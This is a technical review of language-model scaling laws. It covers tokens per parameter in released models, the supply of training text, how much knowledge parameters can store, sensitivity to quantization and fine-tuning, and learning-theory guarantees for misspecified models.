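With the constant step size in Paquette's model, they differ. Each unit of loss produces new optimizer noise, which adds a further κ units of loss over time. If F is the error of the best weights, the long-run loss L satisfies L = F + κL, so

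L = F/(1 − κ)

A larger step size raises κ, which must stay below 1 for training to be stable. At κ = 0.5, the loss settles at twice the approximation error, however many examples the model trains on. Because κ hardly depends on model size in the large models covered by the analysis, this final loss and the approximation error fall at the same rate as N grows. Fitting a sweep of model sizes at that step size would therefore give the correct exponent but a size term twice as large as it should be.

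Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which removes this error in the linear case. But for transformers, nobody has proved that training on unlimited text reaches the best weights. Their loss is not a convex function of the weights, so a run could settle in a region that is good but not the best. Convergence proofs exist for very wide networks whose internal features barely change, but Zhao points out that these proofs may not explain networks that learn their features.

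A sweep might not reveal lasting training error, because the fit can include it in the size term or the floor. The distillation experiments suggest that this error is small, but they could have missed an error equal to a quarter of Chinchilla's size term.

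## Surveys of released models and of the text available to train them

Researchers can vary N and D in their own experiments, but a released model has only one value of each. If its developer has published both, a fitted loss law gives a rough estimate of whether parameters or text limit the model more.

### Tokens per parameter in 257 models

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published a survey of 257 base models, which have completed their main training on text but have not been fine-tuned into products. They included only models whose developers report both N and D, and checked each figure against its source.

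| Models | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Dense, under 1 billion parameters | about 6,800 |
| Dense, 1 billion to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 billion to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts, per active parameter | 1,640 |

Even for the largest dense models, the median ratio of training tokens to parameters is about ten times Chinchilla's ratio of 20, presumably because developers want models that are cheap to run.

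The ratio of tokens to parameters falls with model size largely because small and large models train on similar amounts of text. At the median ratios, a model with 0.5 billion parameters would train on 3.4 trillion tokens and one with 30 billion on 6.3 trillion. The larger model has 60 times the parameters but would train on less than twice the text. Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, even the one with 0.6 billion parameters. Google trained its smaller Gemma 3 models on less text, from 14 trillion tokens for the model with 27 billion parameters down to 2 trillion for the one with 1 billion, but the ratio still rose from about 520 to 2,000.

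With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the size term makes up 89 percent of the excess loss for the 0.5-billion-parameter model in this example and 72 percent for the 30-billion-parameter model. Typical published models of both sizes are therefore parameter-limited.

The survey weights all models equally, regardless of how heavily people use them, so a developer who releases six small models affects the medians more than a developer who releases one large model. It also includes older models such as Pythia and Llama 2 alongside recent ones, which probably lowers the medians.

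In August 2025, the research organization Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the number of training tokens per active parameter in models anyone can download had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or roughly 400 tokens per active parameter.

Part of this growth came from correcting earlier undertraining. A 3.1-fold annual rise to near 400 tokens per parameter in mid-2025 implies a ratio of about 9 in early 2022, well below the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. In Epoch AI's table of models, two large models from 2022, BLOOM and GLM-130B, had only 2 and 3 tokens per parameter. But the ratio kept rising long after developers had passed 20. Alibaba's dense models with about 72 billion parameters used 3 trillion tokens in November 2023, 7 trillion in June 2024 and 18 trillion in September 2024.

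### Active and total parameters

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers of a transformer with many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in February 2026, has 256 experts and uses 8 per token. Only 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters are active for any one token.

The active parameters determine the compute per token. For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the 3.4 × 10^24 in Epoch AI's table. Using the total of 671 billion parameters would give 18 times as much. The total determines how much memory the model needs and how many numbers training can adjust.

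The table gives the counts that developers have published for eight models.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | all | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
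| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | all | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |

Kimi K2 has fewer tokens per parameter than Chinchilla counting all its parameters, but 24 times as many as Chinchilla counting only the active ones. With the replication's constants, its data term is 0.031 nats, and its size term is 0.032 nats using total parameters or 0.107 using active parameters. The choice therefore also determines whether the model seems balanced or clearly parameter-limited. DeepSeek-V3 is similar, with a data term of 0.032 nats and a size term of 0.037 using total parameters or 0.102 using active parameters.

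The constants come from dense models, so neither the active nor the total parameter count is exactly right for a mixture-of-experts model. The active count probably overstates the error due to size. Extra experts can always go unused, so the best weights for a model with them are at least as good as the best weights for a model without them. The total count probably understates the error, since each token passes through only a small part of the network.

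For the same reason, the survey's median of 1,640 is not comparable with the medians for dense models. If the typical mixture-of-experts model had the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, 1,640 tokens per active parameter would be about 90 or 50 tokens per total parameter, respectively. Epoch's trend also uses active parameters, so some of the measured growth comes from the move to mixture-of-experts models, but Alibaba's dense models show that much of the growth comes from longer training.

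### Size and data terms for four dense models

Dense models avoid this ambiguity. The table applies the replication's constants to four of them, with all losses in nats per token.

| | Size term | Data term | Size term's share of excess | Fall in loss from doubling N | Fall in loss from doubling D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 31% | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 52% | 0.017 | 0.017 |
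| Llama 3 8B | 0.173 | 0.032 | 85% | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.044 | 0.031 | 59% | 0.009 | 0.007 |

GPT-3 was data-limited. Llama 3 8B is strongly parameter-limited, since doubling its parameters would lower its loss five times as much as doubling its training text. Llama 3.1 405B is only slightly parameter-limited. According to this fit, the best model for the same training compute would have about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, but its loss would be only 0.001 nats lower.

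However, the conclusion about the 405-billion-parameter model depends on the fit. The next table repeats the last two columns with two coupled laws, in which how much parameters help depends on the amount of text. One law is fitted to Meta's grid in *Skaling*, and the other to the baseline transformers of Huang and colleagues.

| | Meta's grid: doubling N | Meta's grid: doubling D | Huang: doubling N | Huang: doubling D |
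|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.007 | 0.091 | 0.024 | 0.054 |
| Chinchilla | 0.023 | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.018 |

In all three fits, text limited GPT-3 and parameters limit Llama 3 8B. The results differ for the two models in between. For Llama 3.1 405B, text is worth almost twice as much as parameters in one coupled fit and about half as much in the other. With the original unrounded constants from Hoffmann's team, text is also the limit for this model. At its compute budget, the best ratio is about 17 tokens per parameter with the replication's constants, 80 with those from Meta's grid and 8 with Huang's. Meta's choice of 39 is within that range, so these fits cannot determine which resource limits the model more.

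The fits agree better on how much Llama 3 8B could gain from more text than on how much it could gain from more parameters. Unlimited fresh text would lower its loss by 0.032 nats under the additive law and by 0.024 under each of the coupled laws. Unlimited parameters with the same text would lower it by 0.17 nats under the additive law and by 0.37 and 0.54 under the coupled laws. The larger gains come with much lower fitted loss floors, which no sweep has measured. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Llama 3 8B is close to the loss it would reach with unlimited text, but the fits don't establish how far its limited size keeps it above the floor.

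All these numbers rely on constants estimated with other text, tokenizers or training recipes. Common tokenizers produce between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte of text, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), so a loss of 2 nats per token could mean anything from 0.4 to 1.0 nats per byte. Meta's grid used the Llama 3 tokenizer, but its text was 60 percent educational web pages, 30 percent code and 10 percent mathematics, which is probably not the mixture Llama 3 was trained on.

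The extrapolation is also long. The longest run in the replication's data used 318 billion tokens, and Llama 3's training used about 47 times as many. Llama 3 8B is within the range of model sizes in that data, but Llama 3.1 405B has 25 times as many parameters as the largest model. The coupled fits extrapolate even further in size, since Meta's grid stops at 4.9 billion parameters and Huang's fit uses models with at most 271 million.

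### How much public text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of training text in 2022 and revised the estimate in 2024. They took the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as the size of the searchable web, and assumed about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

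Not all of this text is useful for training. They judged from experiments with filtered web text that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without making models significantly worse. They multiplied the result by 3 to 5 to allow for several passes over the same text. They project that this adjusted total, which they call the effective stock, will be about 400 trillion tokens in 2028. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised study, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

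The stock of distinct text is much smaller than the effective stock, which also counts repetition. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, there are about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens. The value of repeating them at this scale is uncertain because nearly all the experiments used small models.

In 2024, the largest training sets had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, much faster than the supply of text on the web, which Villalobos and colleagues assumed grows by at most 10 percent a year. They averaged two projections of demand, one from past growth in training sets and one from expected compute at 20 tokens per parameter. Their median estimate is that a single training run would use the whole effective stock of text in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Training a compute-optimal model on that stock would take about 5 × 10^28 operations,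 over a thousand times as many as Llama 3.1 405B took.

Overtraining uses up the available text sooner. If developers train at five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters with the same compute, they need √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Because training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, the text runs out about a year earlier. Villalobos's team considered a factor of five reasonable, but noted that developers tend to overtrain the most expensive models less. They estimated that Llama 3 8B had nearly 100 times the optimal ratio, but Llama 3 70B only about 10 times. Llama 3.1 405B fits this pattern, at about twice the optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

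At the same growth rate, the largest run would need all 100 trillion distinct tokens by about 2027, so the projection depends on repeating data for the last year or so. Published counts neither confirm nor contradict the trend, which predicts that the largest training set will have 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens, more than the prediction for 2025. GLM-5 used 28.5 trillion, about half the prediction for 2026, but a developer that publishes no counts may have used more.

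The estimate remains the standard one. Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* notes that the AI Index Report for 2026, an annual survey of the field, still includes the estimate that training text could run out between 2026 and 2032.

More recent reporting concerns shortages of text in particular languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, August 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3 percent of web content, compared with almost half for English. Platforms such as WeChat and Douyin do not share their text with outside developers, and some publishers now forbid training on theirs. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028.

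The figure of 1.3 percent may exaggerate the shortage. At that share, the whole searchable web would contain an estimated 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. But according to Epoch AI's table, the dataset behind Skywork-13B, a 2023 model, already contained about 3 trillion tokens of Chinese. Either the developers kept an unusually high proportion of the available text, or there is more Chinese text than this estimate.

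Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and would violate users' privacy. Paying 10 million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues still expect developers to get past the limit, mainly by using synthetic text, learning from other kinds of data and making better use of each token.

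### What developers do about scarce text

High-quality text runs out before text in general. Huang and colleagues, citing the Kimi K2 report, write that the supply of high-quality text now limits pretraining more than compute does. They also write that developers commonly train on the best sources several times, citing the reports on the Allen Institute for AI's open model Olmo 3 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1.

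A developer can repeat a few sources while making little more than one pass over the whole collection. According to Epoch AI's notes, Meta sampled some parts of LLaMA-65B's training text slightly more than once and others less, so the 1.4 trillion training tokens included about 1.34 trillion distinct ones. The Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 32B for 1.5 epochs. Developers of specialized models can repeat their data much more. Epoch lists 10.8 epochs for CodeT5+, a programming model with only 51.5 billion distinct tokens.

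Other developers use language models to produce more text. NVIDIA had a Qwen3 model rephrase web pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This produced 2.1 trillion of the new tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano, which trained on 25 trillion tokens in total. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on a mixture that was 40 percent synthetic text and 15 percent rewritten web pages. Arcee drew on more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the training text of Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model.

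Synthetic text makes published token counts harder to interpret. Since a rewritten page may add little to the original, counting every synthetic token as new can make the estimated data term too small. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence on the value of synthetic text. It had worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the results, but repeated training on model outputs could make later outputs less varied and less realistic.

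Developers also train on data other than text. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by further training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text. A total of 30.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2.5 therefore overstates how much text it was trained on.

Even detailed reports can leave the number of distinct tokens unclear. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B on 8 trillion tokens and then on another trillion, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the second stage used new text or repeated some of the first. The distinction makes little difference to the data term when the overlap is small, but it matters much more when a developer repeats a small specialist collection many times.

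### Closed models and missing counts

OpenAI and Google did not publish how much text they used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues therefore estimated the amount from outside estimates of training compute, about 5 × 10^25 operations for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that compute corresponds to about 13 trillion tokens. Because the estimate assumes this ratio, it is not evidence that either company trained its model at that ratio.

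Compute determines only the product of N and D. The same 5 × 10^25 operations would train a dense model with 650 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, or one with 144 billion on 58 trillion. With the replication's constants, the size term would make up 53 percent of the excess loss in the first case and 77 percent in the second. If the model used a mixture of experts, an outsider would also need its total parameter count.

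Even if we knew N and D, we would also need the number of distinct tokens and the proportion of synthetic text to be sure how far text limits the model. We cannot infer this missing information from the 257 models in Huang's survey, because developers who disclose their counts may make different choices from those who do not. Developers who release a model's weights do not always disclose its token count either. For example, Epoch AI's table has no token counts for Mixtral 8x7B and Jamba 1.5 Large.

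### Why high ratios and scarce text can coexist

The ratio of tokens to parameters measures how much text a model gets for its size, while a shortage depends on the total amount of text available. With 100 trillion distinct tokens, a developer could train a model with 8 billion parameters on 12,500 tokens per parameter in a single pass, but a model with 5 trillion parameters on only 20. Training the larger model would take about 3 × 10^27 operations, 80 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B took. A developer with still more compute would have to repeat text, generate more or accept a lower ratio.

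Overtraining adds to the demand for text because each extra token lowers the loss so little. With the replication's constants, lowering the loss of Llama 3 8B by another 0.01 nats would take either 19 percent more parameters or 2.8 times as much text, which is 42 trillion tokens and a large share of all the distinct text that Villalobos's estimates imply. The model is parameter-limited, but a developer who keeps it small can still run short of text trying to improve it.

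Developers of small models have enough text overall to avoid much repetition. Huang and colleagues calculate that a model trained on their median of 1,040 tokens per parameter would have at least 260 distinct tokens per parameter even if its developer had made four passes over all the text. But developers are short of particular kinds of text, such as good mathematical writing or pages in a less common language. If a collection has 50 billion tokens, the developer has to make 30 passes over it to fill a tenth of a 15-trillion-token run, whatever the model's size.

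## Measurements on finished models: stored facts, rounding and fine-tuning

The conclusion that Llama 3 8B is close to the best loss for its size rests on fitted loss laws. If long training fills a small model's parameters, other measurements should also show that the model holds about as many facts as a network of its size can store, and that further training adds few new ones. Long training also seems to make a model easier to damage by rounding or fine-tuning its weights, but this may have little to do with capacity.

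### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on text about invented people so that the amount of information in the text could be calculated exactly. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. Specifying these six attributes takes 47.6 bits per person. With 10 million people and 160 million possible names, each name adds about 4 bits. The facts about all 10 million people therefore total about 516 million bits, however many sentences describe them.

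They trained mostly GPT-2-style models, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on these biographies and scored only the names and attributes. The model's remaining loss on those tokens gives the number of bits it had not learned. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half.

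In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured memorization as the information in the sequences minus the bits needed to encode them using the model. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

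The two figures differ partly because Morris and colleagues count everything the model memorizes, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, even though their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences. When each person had a single biography with fixed wording, the models stored slightly fewer facts, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to the models using capacity for sentence structure.

A 16-bit weight could in principle hold 16 bits, several times either figure. The experiments therefore measure how much information training stores, and a model of the same size with better weights might hold more.

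### What 8 billion parameters could hold

The table applies the measured rates to a model with 8 billion parameters, 16 times the size of the largest model Allen-Zhu and Li trained. In the rows with unrelated text, seven-eighths of the training tokens described other people, who appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them.

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters |
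|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 29 billion bits |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 16 billion bits |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 8 billion bits |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, with unrelated text | 0.8 | 6 billion bits |
| Facts seen 100 times, with unrelated text | 0.05 | 0.4 billion bits |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together have 20.5 billion words and contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter model could hold all of that at 2 bits per parameter, but not at 1.

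Llama 3 8B trained on far more text than this, 15 trillion tokens or roughly 11 trillion words. Nobody knows how many distinct facts per word that text contains, but at only one percent of the density of Wikipedia and textbooks, the total would be about 77 billion bits, almost five times what the model could store at 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites another estimate, by Lu and colleagues, that memorizing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. So the web probably contains more facts than a small model can hold, but most of them may also appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn them.

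The rows with unrelated text show how easily one problem can be mistaken for the other. At 100 exposures, the unrelated text cut the number of stored facts by a factor of 20. Longer training made up most of the difference, so the model was not full. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the factor from 20 to 2 without extra training.

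A model's capacity for word-for-word memorization fills up much earlier. If a model can memorize 3.6 bits per parameter and text carries about 2.6 bits per token, the loss floor in the replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, then about 1.4 tokens per parameter are enough to fill it. Chinchilla's training text was about 15 times that limit, and Llama 3 8B's was about 1,400 times. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize until they reach capacity, then begin to replace details of particular passages with patterns that also help on new text. A model can therefore reach its memorization limit long before it is overtrained and still have much to learn.

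### Testing models with obscure facts

Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, tried to measure stored knowledge in released models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the country in which an obscure hill lies. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata or concern little-known computer scientists. Six reference models of increasing size determine the tiers. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. The hardest tier contains questions that none of the six can answer.

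Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the average score rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size explained 91 percent of the variance in scores. These figures may exaggerate the relationship somewhat, because Li discarded questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one missed.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters, explaining 67 percent of the variance compared with 41 percent. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, point out that the active counts cover a narrow range, which makes them look like a worse predictor than they are. In an earlier version of the study, the typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.69 with active parameters and 1.49 with total parameters. But Allen-Zhu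 and Li's controlled experiments also support using the total count. Their model with 32 experts per layer used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter. Models such as Kimi K2 can therefore store many more facts than their active parameter counts suggest.

### Objections to the knowledge test

Li also used the test to estimate the sizes of closed models, but the estimates proved unreliable. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models that gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including 86 about researchers who share a name with someone else.

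Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, said that AI agents had produced the study in about four days, and revised it. The revised version removes 89 flawed questions and no longer penalizes wrong answers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion.

The scores also depend on how a model behaves, not just on what it has stored. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its score by 17 points without changing its weights, as much as a twelvefold increase in size would. The average gain across 30 such comparisons was only 2.3 points. Refusals affect the scores too. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 percent of the questions on one of the harder tiers, compared with 15 percent for its predecessor, so a low score may mean that a model is cautious.

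Some of the most heavily trained small models did badly on the test. A group of small Qwen models recalled only as many facts as typical models 30 to 40 percent of their size, while Llama 3.1 70B recalled as many as a typical model several times its size. Extra training evidently did not teach the small Qwen models unusually many obscure facts. They might have had no capacity left for more facts, their training text might have contained few of these facts, or post-training might have made them less likely to attempt an answer.

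How often a fact appears in the training text affects whether a model recalls it. For well-known places and institutions on Wikidata, the models recalled 73 percent of names but only 47 percent of founding years. Li attributes the gap to how rarely a page that mentions, for example, a famous bridge also gives the year it opened. A larger model recalls more of these rare facts, but a small model that misses them may just need to see them more often.

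### Whether newer models of the same size know more

Developers have greatly increased the number of tokens per parameter since 2022. If small models still had room for facts, newer ones should recall more than older ones of the same size. Li tested this with 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, the score rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturb and LawrenceC found a similarly flat trend in the first version's data, and it held in all their checks, including separate adjustments for each developer.

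This rules out the "densing law," at least for obscure facts. The law says that the model size needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. If that held for obscure facts, the score would have risen by 1.29 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. Small models were therefore still improving at other tasks, although changes in post-training may account for much of that.

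The flat trend is weaker evidence that small models cannot store more facts. Over the whole period, the central estimate adds up to a gain of about 4 points, as much as nearly doubling a model's size would give. The top of the interval adds up to about 11 points, equivalent to a fivefold increase in size. Under the additive law with the replication's constants, raising an 8-billion-parameter model's training text from 100 to 1,875 tokens per parameter lowers its loss by as much as multiplying its parameters by 3.5 would. If recall improved in step with loss, a gain of that size would fall inside the interval. So the test cannot distinguish a model that can store no more facts from one that is still learning them at the ordinary, slowing rate.

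Release date is also a poor substitute for the number of training tokens, because developers changed their text and post-training over the same years. A better experiment would test one model on the same questions at several points in its training, to check whether recall of rare facts levels off while the loss is still falling. A reader of the post by Sturb and LawrenceC suggested comparing a distilled model with a heavily overtrained one of the same size. If both have reached their capacity for storing facts, they should recall about the same amount.

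### Rounding the weights

Developers often shrink a finished model by rounding its weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the rounded model needs a quarter of the memory but usually has a higher loss. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that this damage grows with the amount of training. They described the increase in loss as

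C·(D^u/N^v)·e^(−P/w)

where P is the number of bits per weight after rounding and C, u, v and w are fitted constants. More training text lowers the loss before rounding but increases the damage that rounding does. Beyond some point, the formula predicts that more text makes the rounded model worse. Kumar's team fitted their laws to over 465 training runs and tested them on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens.

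One explanation is that longer training packs more information into each weight, leaving less room for error. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on models that were already full, at 2 bits of facts per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits cut this to 0.7 bits. A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of information, so the loss came from the way the rounding changed the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that including the rounding in training might avoid this loss.

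A model can also become sensitive to rounding without storing more. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and each weight is rounded to the nearest of sixteen evenly spaced values over that range. The values are 0.013 apart. If one weight grows to 1 and the range widens to −1 to 1, the spacing becomes 0.133, and rounding errors in the other weights become about ten times as large, even though the group may hold hardly any more information than before.

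Evidence from larger models also suggests that limited capacity is not the main cause of rounding damage. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed open models with up to 32 billion parameters through as many as 15 trillion training tokens. They found that rounding errors rose when the learning rate fell near the end of training, largely regardless of how much text the model had seen. In their own runs of up to 100 billion tokens, changing the training settings made models more robust to rounding. If the main cause were that the parameters had no room left, changing the learning-rate schedule should not help much. The growing damage from rounding is therefore a practical problem for developers of overtrained models, but it is weak evidence about whether those models could learn more.

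### Fine-tuning overtrained models

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. The paper compares two versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the version with more pretraining scored over 2 percent lower on several standard benchmarks.

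Their explanation is that longer training makes the weights more sensitive to any change. Fine-tuning moves the weights to fit new examples, and the same movement does more damage to what a longer-trained model has already learned. Random noise added to the weights had a similar effect, so the harm does not depend on the content of the fine-tuning examples. Near a minimum of the loss, a change of length δ in the weights raises the loss by about

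½·h·δ²

where h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. If the curvature triples, so does the damage.

Greater curvature does not require more stored information. A tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. Adding 0.01 to b changes the output by 1 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. Sensitivity therefore does not show that a model is full, although a full model might well be sensitive because it would have few unused weights to absorb a change.

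The OLMo comparison also has a confounder. Both versions come from a single training run in which the learning rate declined, so the later version had trained at lower learning rates as well as on more text. The results on rounding suggest that the lower learning rates alone could make the weights more sensitive.

In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, small overtrained models kept their advantage over larger, conventionally trained ones after fine-tuning. Springer's result is consistent with this because Springer's team compared one model with a longer-trained version of itself. A small overtrained model can be a better choice than a larger one and still be worse, after fine-tuning, than it would have been with somewhat less pretraining.

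Springer's team also found that the base models kept improving with more pretraining, even as the fine-tuned versions got worse. The base models evidently still had capacity to learn from the extra text.

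## What each limiting regime implies for approximate realizability

A base model that keeps improving with more text may be approaching the true distribution, or only the best approximation that its architecture allows. In learning theory, if the hypothesis class contains the true distribution, a learner can converge to it as the data grows. Agnostic learning drops that assumption and guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the best member of the class.

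### The guarantee that fits each regime

The agnostic guarantee is the right one for a parameter-limited model. More text brings the model closer to the best member of its class, but the class may contain nothing close to the truth. In the loss laws of both Qin and colleagues and *Skaling*, the model's loss stays above the floor even with unlimited fresh text. For Llama 3 8B, the remaining size term is about 0.17 nats per token with the constants from Besiroglu's replication.

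*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) proves an agnostic guarantee for next-token training. With n training sequences of T tokens each, the learned model's divergence from the truth over a whole sequence is at most a constant times that of the best model in the class, plus an estimation error that grows with T and shrinks as 1/n. The proof assumes that the true probability of a token is never more than a fixed multiple of the probability the model gives it.

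The constant does not depend on T, whereas the factor that *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* derives for Hellinger distance grows with T. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of measure, because Kullback-Leibler divergences add up exactly along a sequence and Hellinger distances do not.

Their constant factor is a weaker guarantee than it looks for a parameter-limited model, because the best member's own divergence grows with T. The member with the lowest divergence may also not generate the best text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* proves that the growing factor can affect any training objective that adds up losses token by token. A method that avoids this exists in theory but is computationally impractical.

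For a data-limited model, the class may contain a close match to the truth, but there was too little text to find it. Convergence to the truth is then possible, but a model can benefit from more text even if no close match exists. GPT-3 was data-limited, yet the size term in its loss, about 0.06 nats, would have remained with unlimited text.

If the class does contain the truth, the same paper gives a bound that does not get worse with sequence length. With probability at least 1 − δ,

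h² ≤ 2·ln(M/δ)/n

where h² is the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and true distributions over whole sequences, and M is the number of distributions in the class. Unfortunately, the bound is too loose to be useful for real models. A network with 8 billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(128 billion) settings, so ln M can be as large as 8.9 × 10^10. If the 15 trillion training tokens of Llama 3 8B were independent documents of a thousand tokens each, n would be 15 billion and the bound would be about 12. Since h² can never exceed 2, the developer would need about six times as much text before the bound ruled out anything at all.

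Neither guarantee covers an optimization-limited model. Both assume that the learner finds the member of the class with the lowest training loss or, in a second version of Xu's result, that it takes a Bayesian average over the class. If training stops at worse weights, the model can miss the guarantee even though its class and training text are good enough. If the class contains the truth, gradient-based training provably finds good weights for a simplified language model with fixed features, because that model's loss, unlike a transformer's, is a convex function of the weights.

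### A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis in its class a prior probability and updates it to a posterior probability after every observation. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.7. Their divergences from the truth are 0.020 and 0.087 nats per toss. Each toss therefore favors 0.4 by an average of 0.067 nats, and after 100 tosses the odds are typically about 800 to 1. The learner becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis, and its average loss stays about 0.020 nats per toss higher than if it used the true probability.

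*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, for very general classes, the posterior concentrates near the member with the smallest divergence from the truth. The result requires that the prior give enough weight to the area near that member and that the class not be too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that prior weight near the best member is not enough by itself.

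Both papers mainly treat independent observations, but tokens in a text are not independent. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extends the result to dependent data using the long-run divergence per observation. Under his conditions, the posterior weight of a hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its divergence and the lowest in the class.

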